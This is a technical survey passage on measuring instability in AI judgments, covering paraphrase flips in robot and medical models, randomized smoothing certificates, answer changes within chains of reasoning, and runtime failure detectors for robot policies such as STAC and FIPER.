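Replacing the training instruction with a single paraphrase lowered the robot's success rate by 38 points. Taking the consensus of three paraphrases recovered 5.6 of those points, which is within the margin of error. Sampling one paraphrase four times recovered 10.4 points, presumably by reducing random error, but success was still 27.6 points lower than with the training instruction. Adding the training instruction to the paraphrases helped, but users who phrase a request in their own words don't supply it, and a system that did know it would have done better by following it alone.

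After about an hour of extra training on 210 phrasings, the robot succeeded on 83.6% of attempts with paraphrased instructions, compared with 50.8% for a copy trained for just as long on the original instructions. For a model tuned this narrowly, a flip under rewording seems to indicate that the training data need more phrasings, and voting at run time is a poor substitute for adding them.

Disagreement between paraphrases was also only a weak warning of failure. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.60 on OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger relative of the same model, in scenes with an added distractor object, although the signal was available from the first step, before other detectors became informative. Random crops and slight lighting changes to the camera image produced about four times as much disagreement, but its AUROC over the first five steps was 0.51. A large reaction to an altered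 input is therefore not necessarily informative, and a threshold set for one kind of alteration won't carry over to another.

Stable output under rewording can be misleading too. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT fetched the original target object 96% of the time even when the instruction named a different one, because the scene alone was enough to identify the task. Paraphrases made almost no difference there only because the model barely needed the instruction. On another set, where only the instruction identified the task, a paraphrase lowered the model's score by 10.4 points.

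Language models can also read several wordings of a question before giving one answer. Faghih and colleagues had seven models paraphrase each question and then answer it. Six gave more right answers, but most of those six also attempted far more questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer much less often. If a wrong answer is worse than none, paraphrasing made its results worse.

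### When the paraphrase changes the task

A flip counts as instability only if the right answer stayed the same, and automatic checks do not guarantee this. In the robot study, a language model approved all 240 paraphrases used in the evaluations. One of the researchers, without seeing which type or set of tasks each paraphrase came from, then checked whether a robot that did exactly what the original said would also have done exactly what the paraphrase said, and judged that 78 of them (32%) changed the task. Only two of the ten tasks in the table's experiment had three paraphrases that all kept the meaning.

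The loss of success remains without these bad paraphrases. When Li and colleagues recalculated each loss using only the paraphrases judged equivalent, every figure stayed inside its original 95% interval. But the robots did respond to changes in meaning. On tasks that the robot can identify only from the instruction, base OpenVLA lost 55.8 points with task-changing paraphrases and 31.8 with equivalent ones. Part of the extra loss probably came from the robot following the changed instruction.

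Paraphrases that change the right answer matter more for a single flip than for an average. Suppose a model understands every instruction perfectly and each paraphrase has a 32% chance of changing the right answer. With three paraphrases, the model's answer would flip at least once on 1 − 0.68³, or 69%, of tasks, even though the model was never uncertain. The 32% comes from one strict reader, and the checks used by Faghih and colleagues seem to have let far fewer bad paraphrases through. Still, an agent whose answer flips should compare the two wordings again before treating the flip as uncertainty. This adds little extra work, because the agent needs to check only the paraphrases that changed its answer.

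### Fragile answers that are right

A model's judgments can also be very sensitive to wording but still usually right. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, 861 yes/no questions about chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Each question had about five paraphrases. At least one paraphrase changed the model's answer on 74% of the questions, yet the model was right on 78.7%.

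These two figures limit how well flips could work as a warning. The model was wrong on 21.3% of the questions, so even if all its wrong answers flipped, at least 53% of the questions had a correct answer that also flipped. A system that abstained after any flip would withhold about three quarters of its answers, and at least 71% of those would have been right.

The 74% partly reflects how many chances each question had to flip. In *PSF-Med* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan report a flip rate of only 13.1% for the same model on PadChest, but that is the share of paraphrases that changed the answer, and the questions were different. If flips were independent, at that rate about half of all questions with five paraphrases each would flip at least once.

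The two researchers had also adapted the model by training a small part of it on 2,000 questions to be accurate and consistent. On PadChest, the adapted model flipped on 13% of the questions and was right on 91.4%. On X-rays from the American collection that supplied its training questions, its accuracy was 80.6%, slightly below the original model's 84.7%. The researchers then asked whether they could predict from a single query which answers would flip, using the entropy of the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", which is highest when the two are equal.

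A paraphrase typically shifts the model's log-odds only a little, so it usually changes the answer only if the model was near even odds. For example, a shift of 0.5 against the current answer would flip a "yes" with a probability of 0.55 (log-odds 0.20) but not one with a probability of 0.95 (log-odds 2.94).

This entropy predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.823 and errors with an AUROC of 0.862. When the system answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy, its error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3%, and the share of answers that flipped fell from 12.1% to 5.7%. Per 1,000 questions, this avoids about 60 of 86 errors but withholds about 140 correct answers. The agent can tell how close a judgment is to flipping from a single query, without sending any paraphrases.

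The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and the study covers only yes/no questions about chest X-rays. Sadanandan and Behzadan advise resetting the threshold at each hospital. A high AUROC for predicting flips can also be misleading. LLaVA-Rad, a second medical model, reached 0.95 before adaptation, but it answered "yes" to about 90% of the questions. It rarely flipped, and the flips occurred on its few lowest-confidence answers.

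As with the robots, a low flip rate may mean that the model is ignoring part of its input. *PSF-Med* reports that MedGemma-27B flipped on 9.4% of questions in one test, while the smaller MedGemma-4B flipped on 18.2%. When a blank gray image replaced the X-ray, the larger model gave the same answer as before 85% of the time and the smaller one 66%. The larger model thus seems steadier partly because it guesses the answer from the question. An agent that relies on stable judgments should also check that changing the evidence changes those judgments.

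### Voting over noisy copies

The methods so far estimate instability from a handful of alterations, but randomized smoothing can prove that no sufficiently small alteration will change a judgment. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard version for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. It abstains if the vote between the top two labels is too close to establish which is really ahead.

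Let p₁ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The vote's winner is then certain to stay the same for every alteration of the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. The radius is a Euclidean distance over all the pixel values, each scaled from 0 to 1. An alteration of size 0.64 could change one pixel by 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about five levels each.

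The proof works because the noisy copies of an image overlap heavily with those of a slightly altered image. With two labels, Cohen and colleagues show that an alteration of size d can lower the winning label's probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ). At d = 0.64, this bound is Φ(1.28 − 1.28) = 0.5, the point at which the label could lose its majority.

The system has to estimate p₁ from a finite number of copies and use a cautious lower bound. If all n copies get the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001 to the power 1/n. With σ = 0.5, ten unanimous copies give a bound of 0.501 and a radius of almost zero, while 100 give 0.933 and a radius of 0.75. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per image on the ImageNet benchmark. With σ = 0.25, 49% of the images got a label that was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. More noise allows larger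 radii but hides more of the image, and the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

Returning a label without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. The drop shows that these abstentions were mostly caused by too few copies rather than by doubt about the label. At the 99.9% confidence level, the system needs a vote of about 67 to 33 with 100 copies, but 5,200 to 4,800 is enough with 10,000. An agent designed to be cautious about narrow majorities therefore needs a separate threshold on the vote share or the radius.

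The certificate also applies only to the vote, not to the original classifier's answer. It guarantees that the label is stable but not that it is correct, so a classifier that labels every image a cat would get an unlimited radius.

### What such guarantees cover for text

Gaussian noise can't be added to words directly, because words aren't numbers. It can be added to the vectors that represent words inside a model, but Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) write in *AdaptDel* that the resulting certificates typically don't cover even a single edit to the text. Their method instead deletes words at random, takes a vote over the shortened texts, and certifies that the winning label will stay the same after up to r insertions, deletions and substitutions.

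In the simplest case, the method deletes each word with probability ψ, and someone substitutes r words. With probability ψʳ, the deletions remove all r of those words, so the original and altered texts are reduced to the same words and get the same label. The substitutions can therefore lower the winning label's vote share by at most 1 − ψʳ. If the share is 0.95 and ψ is 0.9, five substitutions leave at least 0.54, still a majority. If ψ is 0.5, a single substitution could lower the share to 0.45.

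Useful guarantees of this kind thus require deleting most of the text. The topic of a news article may still be clear after that, but an instruction to turn left probably won't be. Huang and colleagues vary the deletion rate with the length of the text, since longer texts can lose more words. This lets them certify far more altered texts.

A more basic problem is that the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing "Is there a pneumothorax?" to "Is there no pneumothorax?" takes one substitution and reverses the correct answer. "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" asks the same thing as the first question in almost entirely different words. A certificate that the answer stays the same after one edit would cover the negated question, even though its answer should change, and would not cover the paraphrase.

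Other successors define the permitted changes by meaning. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models against synonym swaps, using synonyms drawn from a dictionary-like database and measures of word similarity. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists harmless rewordings of each text and changes that matter, such as a negation or a different quantity. It checks that every harmless rewording moves the text's numerical representation less than any important change does. This tests for both overreacting to harmless rewordings and underreacting to important changes, but the guarantee covers only the listed rewordings and applies to the representation, not a model's answer.

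Smoothing is harder still for generated text, because two outputs are rarely identical. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend it to this case, provided that a separate classifier with a known limit on its error rate can compare the outputs. They also find that smoothing can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples with little loss.

For everyday variation such as typos and formatting, a guarantee against the worst case may be more than an agent needs. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, instead bound how far random changes to a prompt are likely to move one of the model's internal scores. With probability at least 1 − φ, the score stays within

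ε = C + √(V·m / φ)

of its original value on all m prompts in a set. C is the largest average shift that the changes cause on any of these prompts, and V is a limit on the variance around that average. Reducing the variance to zero would still leave C, just as resampling leaves the bias in the decomposition of Li and colleagues. Smoothing doesn't remove it either, because a vote over altered prompts can only reflect how the model performs on altered prompts. Zhou and colleagues therefore estimate the shift and subtract it from the score. They find that this helps on some tasks and not on others, since random changes sometimes push a score away from the decision threshold and make the answer more stable.

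## Answers that change during one chain of reasoning

Resampling and rewording compare finished answers. A model that reasons in writing also has a provisional answer at every point along the way, and researchers can read it off as follows:

1. The model writes its full chain of reasoning, and the researchers divide it into steps, such as sentences or blocks of 512 tokens.
2. They cut a copy of the chain after the first step, add a marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and let the model complete the answer.
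3. They do the same with copies cut after each later step. The original chain stays as it was.

Cutting off a chain of reasoning at several points and forcing the model to answer at each one gives a sequence of answers, such as C, C, B, C, D, D, D. Sampling several answers at each cut and computing their entropy gives a sequence of entropies, or entropy trajectory. Some studies instead let the model continue reasoning from the cut until it reaches an answer.

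Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can give a very different result from letting it finish. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, distinguish π, the chance that an answer forced now is right, from Φ, the chance that the finished chain will be right. Stopping now changes expected accuracy by π − Φ. If Φ is 0.5, stopping helps when π is 0.75 and hurts when π is 0.25, so a forecast of Φ alone is not enough to decide whether to stop.

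They also showed that a forced answer can change even when the model would still reach the same conclusion if it kept reasoning. At 90 points where a small DeepSeek model's forced answer was right, they inserted a sentence that announced an error and gave a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right only 32% of the time. When the model kept reasoning instead, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

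### Entropy that rises along the way

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had the model Qwen2.5-7B solve mathematics problems in a handful of steps and drew five continuations from the end of each step. Call a chain steady if its entropy never rises from one step to the next, apart from a tolerance of 0.01. On GSM8K, steady chains were right 93.2% of the time and the others 81.7%. On MATH-500, a harder set of 500 problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. Accuracy also fell with each further rise:

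| Number of rises | GSM8K chains | Right | MATH-500 chains | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 898 | 93.2% | 135 | 63.7% |
| 1 | 302 | 86.4% | 173 | 43.4% |
| 2 | 83 | 72.3% | 120 | 24.2% |
| 3 or more | 36 | 63.9% | 72 | 9.7% |

These counts imply an AUROC of about 0.65 on GSM8K and 0.72 on MATH-500, similar to that of repeated full runs. On GSM8K, 61 of the 138 wrong answers came from steady chains, so an alarm based on rises would have missed 44% of the errors.

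In a pilot with 300 GSM8K problems, the total fall in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict errors (its correlation with correctness was −0.06). This makes sense, since a chain that moves steadily toward a wrong answer can lose as much entropy as one that moves toward the right answer. Among chains with at least one rise in entropy, the size of the largest rise didn't predict errors either.

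Some of the rises must be noise. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.95 at every step, five samples all agree 77% of the time. The samples then have about a one in six chance of going from unanimous to divided between any two successive steps by luck alone. Longer chains have more steps where this can happen, although Zhao found that steadiness still predicted correctness after controlling for length.

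The evidence has other weaknesses. Zhao tested only two small, older models, and Qwen's chains averaged about 235 tokens, whereas current reasoning models often write thousands. In the pilot, 31% of the steady chains were wrong. The model also got only 63% of the pilot's random sample of GSM8K right, compared with about 90% of the full set. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, so something in the setup probably differed. In three further runs of 300 problems each, steady chains had an advantage of 5 to 14 percentage points, compared with 22 in the pilot.

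Plain voting did slightly better than steadiness in the pilot, though the difference is within the margin of error. When each method answered 73.7% of the problems, ranking them by agreement among three full chains gave 70.6% accuracy, and ranking them by steadiness gave 68.8%. Voting also used fewer tokens, 831 per problem compared with about 1,500 for the entropy trajectories.

### Answers that settle early

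On many tasks, a model's answer rarely changes during reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-4B answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Its answer changed on only 32% of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The answer never changed on 98% of the queries that asked the model to choose a tool, compared with 59% of multiple-choice questions and 19% of numerical problems. An agent that watched for changes in its choice of tool would almost never get a warning, whether or not the choice was right.

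Many of the changes that did occur were brief. On numerical problems, the answer changed 7.2 times per chain on average, and about half of these changes were followed by a return to the earlier answer within three steps. Datta and colleagues filter out such brief changes by accepting a new answer only once it has appeared at k consecutive steps. With k = 2, the sequence C, C, B, C, D, D, D contains one change instead of three. This kind of smoothing reduced the average on numerical problems to 1.6 changes. The rule uses only past steps, so an agent can apply it while reasoning, but it registers a lasting change k − 1 steps late.

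The wording of a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for measuring its answer directly. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a model's answer from its internal activity. In one response, the classifier predicted the final answer with high confidence from the first step, although the model wrote that it needed to "recall the term". In another, the classifier's prediction shifted just as the model wrote out a realization about the programming language Python.

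### Changes that are corrections

A model can change its answer because its reasoning is working. If there are only two possible answers and the probability of the right one rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, the entropy goes from 0.33 to 0.69 and back to 0.33, so Zhao's test counts this successful correction as unsteady. A fall from 0.9 through 0.5 to 0.1 produces the same entropies, so entropy can show that the answer is in doubt but not whether it is getting better or worse.

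Corrections are common in long reasoning. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on MATH-500 three times, giving 1,500 chains, and forced an answer every 64 tokens. The first time three answers in a row agreed, with no hedging words such as "wait", that answer was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the finished chains. In one case, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before reaching the right one, 46.

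In 736 of the chains, the model abandoned an answer it had previously agreed on, and 15.8% of those chains ended with a wrong answer. The published figures imply an error rate of about 3% for the other chains. Abandoning an answer was therefore a sign of higher risk, but an agent that abstained after every such change would have withheld about 620 right answers to avoid 116 wrong ones.

The early answers were often little more than placeholders. When Mo and colleagues used two wordings to ask for the answer at the same point in a chain, the responses differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the chain but only 16% in the final third. They also simulated a rule that stops the chain after 12 matching answers. It stopped 216 times on an answer that the model would later have changed. Stopping prevented a correction in 155 of those cases and preserved a correct answer in only 16.

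Zhou, Rong and Lin measured such losses directly. They took 379 points in a small model's reasoning at which its forced answer was right and ran four fresh continuations from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the points, and most of the losses came from a few problems.

Recoveries can also outnumber collapses when the extra computation goes into more samples instead of a longer chain. Wang, Tsang and Qian (2026), in *AERA*, combined 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64 responses to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. In 792 steps from one number of responses to the next, the combined answer went from wrong to right 42 times and from right to wrong 14 times. Recoveries were three times as common partly because many answers were wrong to begin with. At each step, about 8% of wrong answers recovered and about 5% of right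 ones collapsed. Confidence did not reliably indicate which way an answer would change, since the majority grew in six of the 14 collapses.

Right answers are not always more stable than wrong ones. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's chance of reaching the right answer from many points in a chain by running 128 continuations from each. They used problems from a difficult high-school mathematics competition and looked only at chains that ended in the right answer. The chance of success rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of these chains, depending on the model. In 20% of the correct chains from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, it stayed near zero until the very end, usually because the model had guessed, and a rerun would rarely produce the right answer again.

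### Regenerating the end of a chain

Prefix consistency tests whether an answer stays the same when the model redoes only the last part of its reasoning. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each finished chain after 75% of its tokens, had the model write a new ending, and compared the two answers. A different answer shows that the first three quarters of the chain did not determine the conclusion. It cannot be the result of more thought, because the reasoning before the cut is fixed.

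Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five models and four sets of mathematics and science problems. The table shows four of these combinations. Its last two columns assume that half of the answers were right before the test and show how likely an answer would be to be right after it.

| Model and problems | Right answers that reappear | Wrong answers that reappear | AUROC | Right, if it reappears | Right, if it changes |
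|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, science olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% | 0.72 | 75% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 mathematics | 95.5% | 61.7% | 0.67 | 61% | 11% |
| Nemotron3-30B, Brumo 2025 mathematics | 75.6% | 15.3% | 0.80 | 83% | 22% |
| Nemotron2-9B, science olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% | 0.54 | 55% | 47% |

On AIME, a changed answer is strong evidence of error, but an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that it is correct, because most wrong answers don't change either. For Nemotron2-9B on science questions, whether the answer changes is weak evidence either way.

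The AUROCs are modest, but they are calculated only among chains for the same problem, which an agreement score cannot rank. Prefix consistency thus gives some evidence of whether a particular attempt has failed. It was the best of six signals in 15 of the 20 combinations. The other signals included the model's stated confidence and several based on token probabilities.

Iwase and colleagues use the test to weight votes. In one version, an answer that appears in both the original chain and its regenerated copy gets a weight of 1, and an answer that appears in only one of them gets 1/8. Suppose that there are only two possible answers, that a fraction p of the original chains are right, and that right and wrong answers reappear with probabilities r_C and r_W. A chain whose answer changes gives equal weight to both sides, so only the persistent answers matter. With enough chains, the right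 answer wins if

p · r_C > (1 − p) · r_W, or p > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

With the first row's figures, the threshold is 0.223 / 0.883, or about 0.25, whereas an ordinary vote needs more than 0.5. In practice, to come close to ordinary voting's best accuracy, the weighted vote used a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting, and up to 21 times fewer. It helped little, or used more tokens, where a single chain was already almost as accurate as a vote.

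The method requires access to the full reasoning and the ability to restart the model partway through it. Many developers of commercial models hide the reasoning or show only a summary, so only the developers can use the method on those models.

### Repeated, late and single changes

Repeated reversal is the best-supported warning sign. In Zhao's data, chains with two or more rises in entropy were wrong much more often than chains with one. Wang, Tsang and Qian found a similar pattern on GSM8K when they combined the answers from a growing number of responses. Of the 34 questions where the combined answer switched between right and wrong exactly once, one ended wrong, compared with six of the 17 where it switched at least twice. These numbers are small, and an agent could not count such switches without knowing the right answers, though it could count returns to an answer it had abandoned.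 It is unclear whether to include the brief detours that Datta and colleagues filter out as noise, because their study did not test whether these detours predict errors.

A single change is a much weaker sign, especially early in a long chain, where the first answer may have been a placeholder. It suggests that the question is harder than average, as the error rates of 16% and 3% show, but the new answer is usually better.

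The evidence on late reversals is indirect. Late answers depend less on how the researchers ask for them, so a late change is more likely to reflect a real change in the reasoning. A late change also leaves less time for further correction. But Zhou, Rong and Lin found that late reasoning still improves answers. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among a 7-billion-parameter model's unfinished chains fell by 4.4 percentage points because easy problems finished early and left the group. Their departure lowered accuracy by 24.4 points, while the chains that kept running gained 20.0. A late reversal is therefore often a sign of a hard problem, but it doesn't show that the change was a mistake. Regenerating the ending is a more direct test because it shows whether the new answer persists.

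## Judgments that change from one time step to the next

Resampling, rewording and cutting a chain of reasoning short all leave the question unchanged. But the surroundings of a robot or self-driving car change between judgments, so a monitor has to distinguish unstable judgments from those that change correctly, as when a traffic light turns green.

One way to do this is to track a belief about something that stays the same, such as what kind of object is ahead, and check whether it changes more than new evidence could justify. Another is to compare two plans made a fraction of a second apart for the same future moment.

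### How much a belief should move

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, give a test that requires knowing neither the right answer nor the evidence. Let pₜ be the probability that an observer assigns at time t to some fact, such as that the object ahead is a vehicle. The movement of the belief is the sum of its squared changes:

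m = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

The observer's uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero at certainty. If the observer updates rationally, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

This holds because rational observers cannot predict the direction of their own next update. If they expected new evidence to raise their estimate, they should have raised it already. The average of pₜ₊₁, given everything known at time t, is therefore pₜ. For a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁). The first factor is known at time t and the second averages zero, so the product averages zero.

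For example, someone watching two coin tosses starts with a belief of 0.25 that both will land heads. If the first lands tails, the belief drops to 0 and the movement is 1/16. If the first lands heads, the belief rises to 0.5, then goes to 0 or 1 after the second toss, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

Suppose that a driving system's probability for "vehicle" goes 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8. Each change is 0.6, so the movement is 3 × 0.6² = 1.08. Uncertainty started at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and cannot fall below zero, so a rational observer's movement would average at most 0.16, however much evidence arrived. The observed movement is almost seven times that limit.

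This is suspicious but not proof of irrationality. Movement is never negative, so if it reached 1.08 more than 0.16 / 1.08 = 15% of the time, its average would exceed 0.16. A rational observer could therefore produce this much movement up to 15% of the time. This limit is loose. In a 2019 version of the paper, the same reasoning puts the 5% cut-off at a movement of 5 for a belief that starts at 0.5, while simulations suggest it is closer to 1.31.

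The exact back-and-forth pattern has a tighter limit. A rational belief of 0.2 can rise to 0.8 at most a quarter of the time, because otherwise its expected later value would be above 0.2. The same limit applies to the fall back to 0.2 and to the second rise, so the whole sequence has a probability of at most 1/64, or about 1.6%. A car that tracks thousands of objects a day could still produce dozens of such sequences even if it updated its beliefs perfectly.

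The test is much stronger when averaged over many sequences. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. They recommend using the averaged test only on data with a total movement of at least 3. The test therefore seems better suited to auditing a system's logs than to raising an alarm about one object.

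The test also assumes that the fact being judged doesn't change. The type of object ahead stays the same, but whether the lane is clear can change, unless the question names a particular moment. The test mainly detects beliefs that drift back toward even odds. What people call flicker is close to an overreaction that the next update reverses. For such overreactions, Augenblick and Rabin expect a simpler test to be more powerful, which checks whether a rise in the belief tends to be followed by a fall.

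Measurement noise can make even a rational system look unstable. Suppose a model's true probability stays at 0.5, and a monitor estimates it at each step from ten samples. Each estimate has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.025, so the squared difference between successive estimates averages 0.05. After ten steps, the apparent movement averages 0.5, twice the highest average possible for a rational observer, even though the true probability never changed. A monitor that estimates probabilities by sampling has to subtract this noise before judging whether the model is unstable.

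In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected for such noise when they tested five leading language models. The models chose batches of experiments in chemistry and biology, saw the results and chose again. A separate language model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought it was that each option belonged to the best candidate. All five changed their beliefs more than the data justified, mostly after the first batch. If other agents behave similarly, some of their early flips are overreactions to new evidence, even when the evidence is real.

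Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak signals but underreact to strong ones. A system with the same tendency would change its judgment too readily over a stream of slightly informative video frames and too slowly after one decisive frame.

### Comparing a robot's successive plans

Many robots plan several actions ahead. A policy, the model that turns camera images into movements, might plan 16 actions, carry out the first eight and then plan again. The last eight actions of the old plan and the first eight of the new one then cover the same moments. Temporal consistency is how closely such successive judgments match.

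Two individual plans can differ for harmless reasons, because many policies draw their plans at random. If going left or right around an obstacle works equally well, one draw may go left and the next right without any change in the policy's preferences. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, therefore draw a batch of plans at each step and compare the batches. Their method, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), adds up the differences:

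η = Σᵢ D(Pᵢ, Qᵢ₊₁)

Pᵢ is the distribution of actions in plan i during the shared moments, and Qᵢ₊₁ is the distribution of actions in the next plan during those same moments. D is a statistical distance, which is zero if the distributions are identical. One option for D is the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures whether plans from different batches are less alike than plans from the same batch. D is close to zero if both batches split evenly between left and right, but large if the first goes left and the second goes right.

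STAC raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers record the final scores of successful runs and take, for example, the 95th percentile. They need no examples of failure. With enough recordings, this limits false alarms to about 5% in new runs under the same conditions. With only ten, a new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so no threshold based on those scores can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9%.

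In Agia (2026), *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, STAC detected failures with 96% accuracy on a simulated task of two mobile robots closing a box. The test included boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and the policy succeeded with these 41% of the time. STAC wrongly flagged 7% of those successful runs. Three other detectors, which measured how unfamiliar the camera images were, flagged all of them. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

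STAC caught only 44% of failures in which the robot acted consistently, for example by stalling or confidently putting an object in the wrong place. To catch more of these, Agia added a vision-language model that watches a video of the run and judges whether the robot is making progress. Together, STAC and the model caught 93%, but the model (GPT-4o) took 14 seconds on average to respond, too slow to prevent a collision.

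*EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) uses the STAC score to decide when to ask vision-language models for corrections. On four simulated tasks with one robot arm, average success rose from 72.2% to 76.2%. The gain depends on the quality of the corrections as well as their timing, so it is only weak evidence that STAC picks good moments to intervene.

### Scores that grow with the length of a run

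A running total such as η can only increase, and failed runs tend to be longer because a robot stops when it completes its task but otherwise continues until time runs out. In one of Li and colleagues' simulated tests, successful runs took a median of 13 planning steps and failed runs 28, and the number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.00. A temporal consistency score based on the whole run also had an AUROC of 1.00, even though it used the highest value over a short window instead of a total. Over the first five steps, the score's AUROC was 0.63, which was not distinguishable from chance with only 14 failures.

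An alarm based on a running total may therefore go off mainly because the task is taking a long time. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* and instead add up scores over only the most recent steps. Scores from a single step did worse because isolated oddities caused most successful runs to be flagged.

Their method, FIPER, raises an alarm only if two conditions hold at once:

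1. The robot's recent observations are unfamiliar. A small neural network learns, from successful runs, to imitate a second network with fixed random weights. It imitates poorly on unfamiliar inputs, so its error serves as the score.
2. The policy's planned actions are scattered. FIPER samples a batch of plans and calculates the entropy of the proposed actions, then adds this up over recent steps. Plans that split cleanly between left and right have low entropy, while plans that point in all directions have high entropy.

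The second condition avoids a weakness of STAC. When a policy that was split between left and right settles on left, its distribution of plans changes sharply, and STAC counts this as inconsistency. The entropy correctly falls at that moment, because the policy is no longer split.

| Detector and test | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, closing a box (simulated) | 99% | 6% | 7 seconds with familiar boxes, 15 with unfamiliar ones |
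| STAC, pushing a chair (real robot) | 80% | 10% | 10 seconds |
| FIPER, looser threshold, five tasks | 91% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
| FIPER, stricter threshold, five tasks | 72% | 16% | 47% of the time limit |

The rows for STAC and FIPER can't be compared directly because the tasks differ. When Römer and colleagues ran both on the same five tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was 0.78 and STAC's was 0.68. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, STAC scored 0.71, while Agia reports more than 0.90 on the same data. The retest averaged over several thresholds and used recent steps instead of a running total, so some of the original accuracy may have come from the length of the runs.

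FIPER's false alarms are also more frequent than its settings suggest. The thresholds nominally allowed 1% to 10% of successful runs to trigger an alarm, but many test runs took place under altered conditions, where those rates aren't guaranteed. The looser threshold has no formal guarantee under any conditions. If a robot failed in 100 of 1,000 runs, that threshold would catch 91 of the failures but also flag 315 of the 900 successes, so more than three quarters of the alarms would be false. When only one of the two conditions was required for an alarm, the looser threshold flagged 95% of successful runs.

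### Using one plan instead of many

Drawing a batch of plans at every step takes extra computation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, instead compare the single plan that the robot is already following with its next one. The error is the mean squared difference over the n moments that the plans share:

e = (1 / (n·d)) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ(old) − aᵢ(new)‖²

Here aᵢ is the action planned for moment i, and d is the number of values in each action, such as joint positions. If the old plan puts a gripper at 10, 12 and 14 centimeters and the new one at 10, 11 and 12, the error is (0 + 1 + 4) / 3, or about 1.7. A small neural network combines this error with the overall size of the planned movements, the elapsed time and a description of the task. It adds about three milliseconds per step, but unlike STAC and FIPER it has to be trained on failed runs as well as successful ones.

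Using only the first quarter of each run, ActProbe had an average AUROC of 0.76 across nine tests with four robot policies. In the seven tests that also included the plan comparison without a trained network, ActProbe averaged 0.76 and the simple comparison averaged 0.69, which is most of the improvement over chance (0.5). These early results may be inflated. If the first quarter was a quarter of each run's actual length, it contained more steps in failed runs than in successful ones, and the network could have used the elapsed time to tell them apart.

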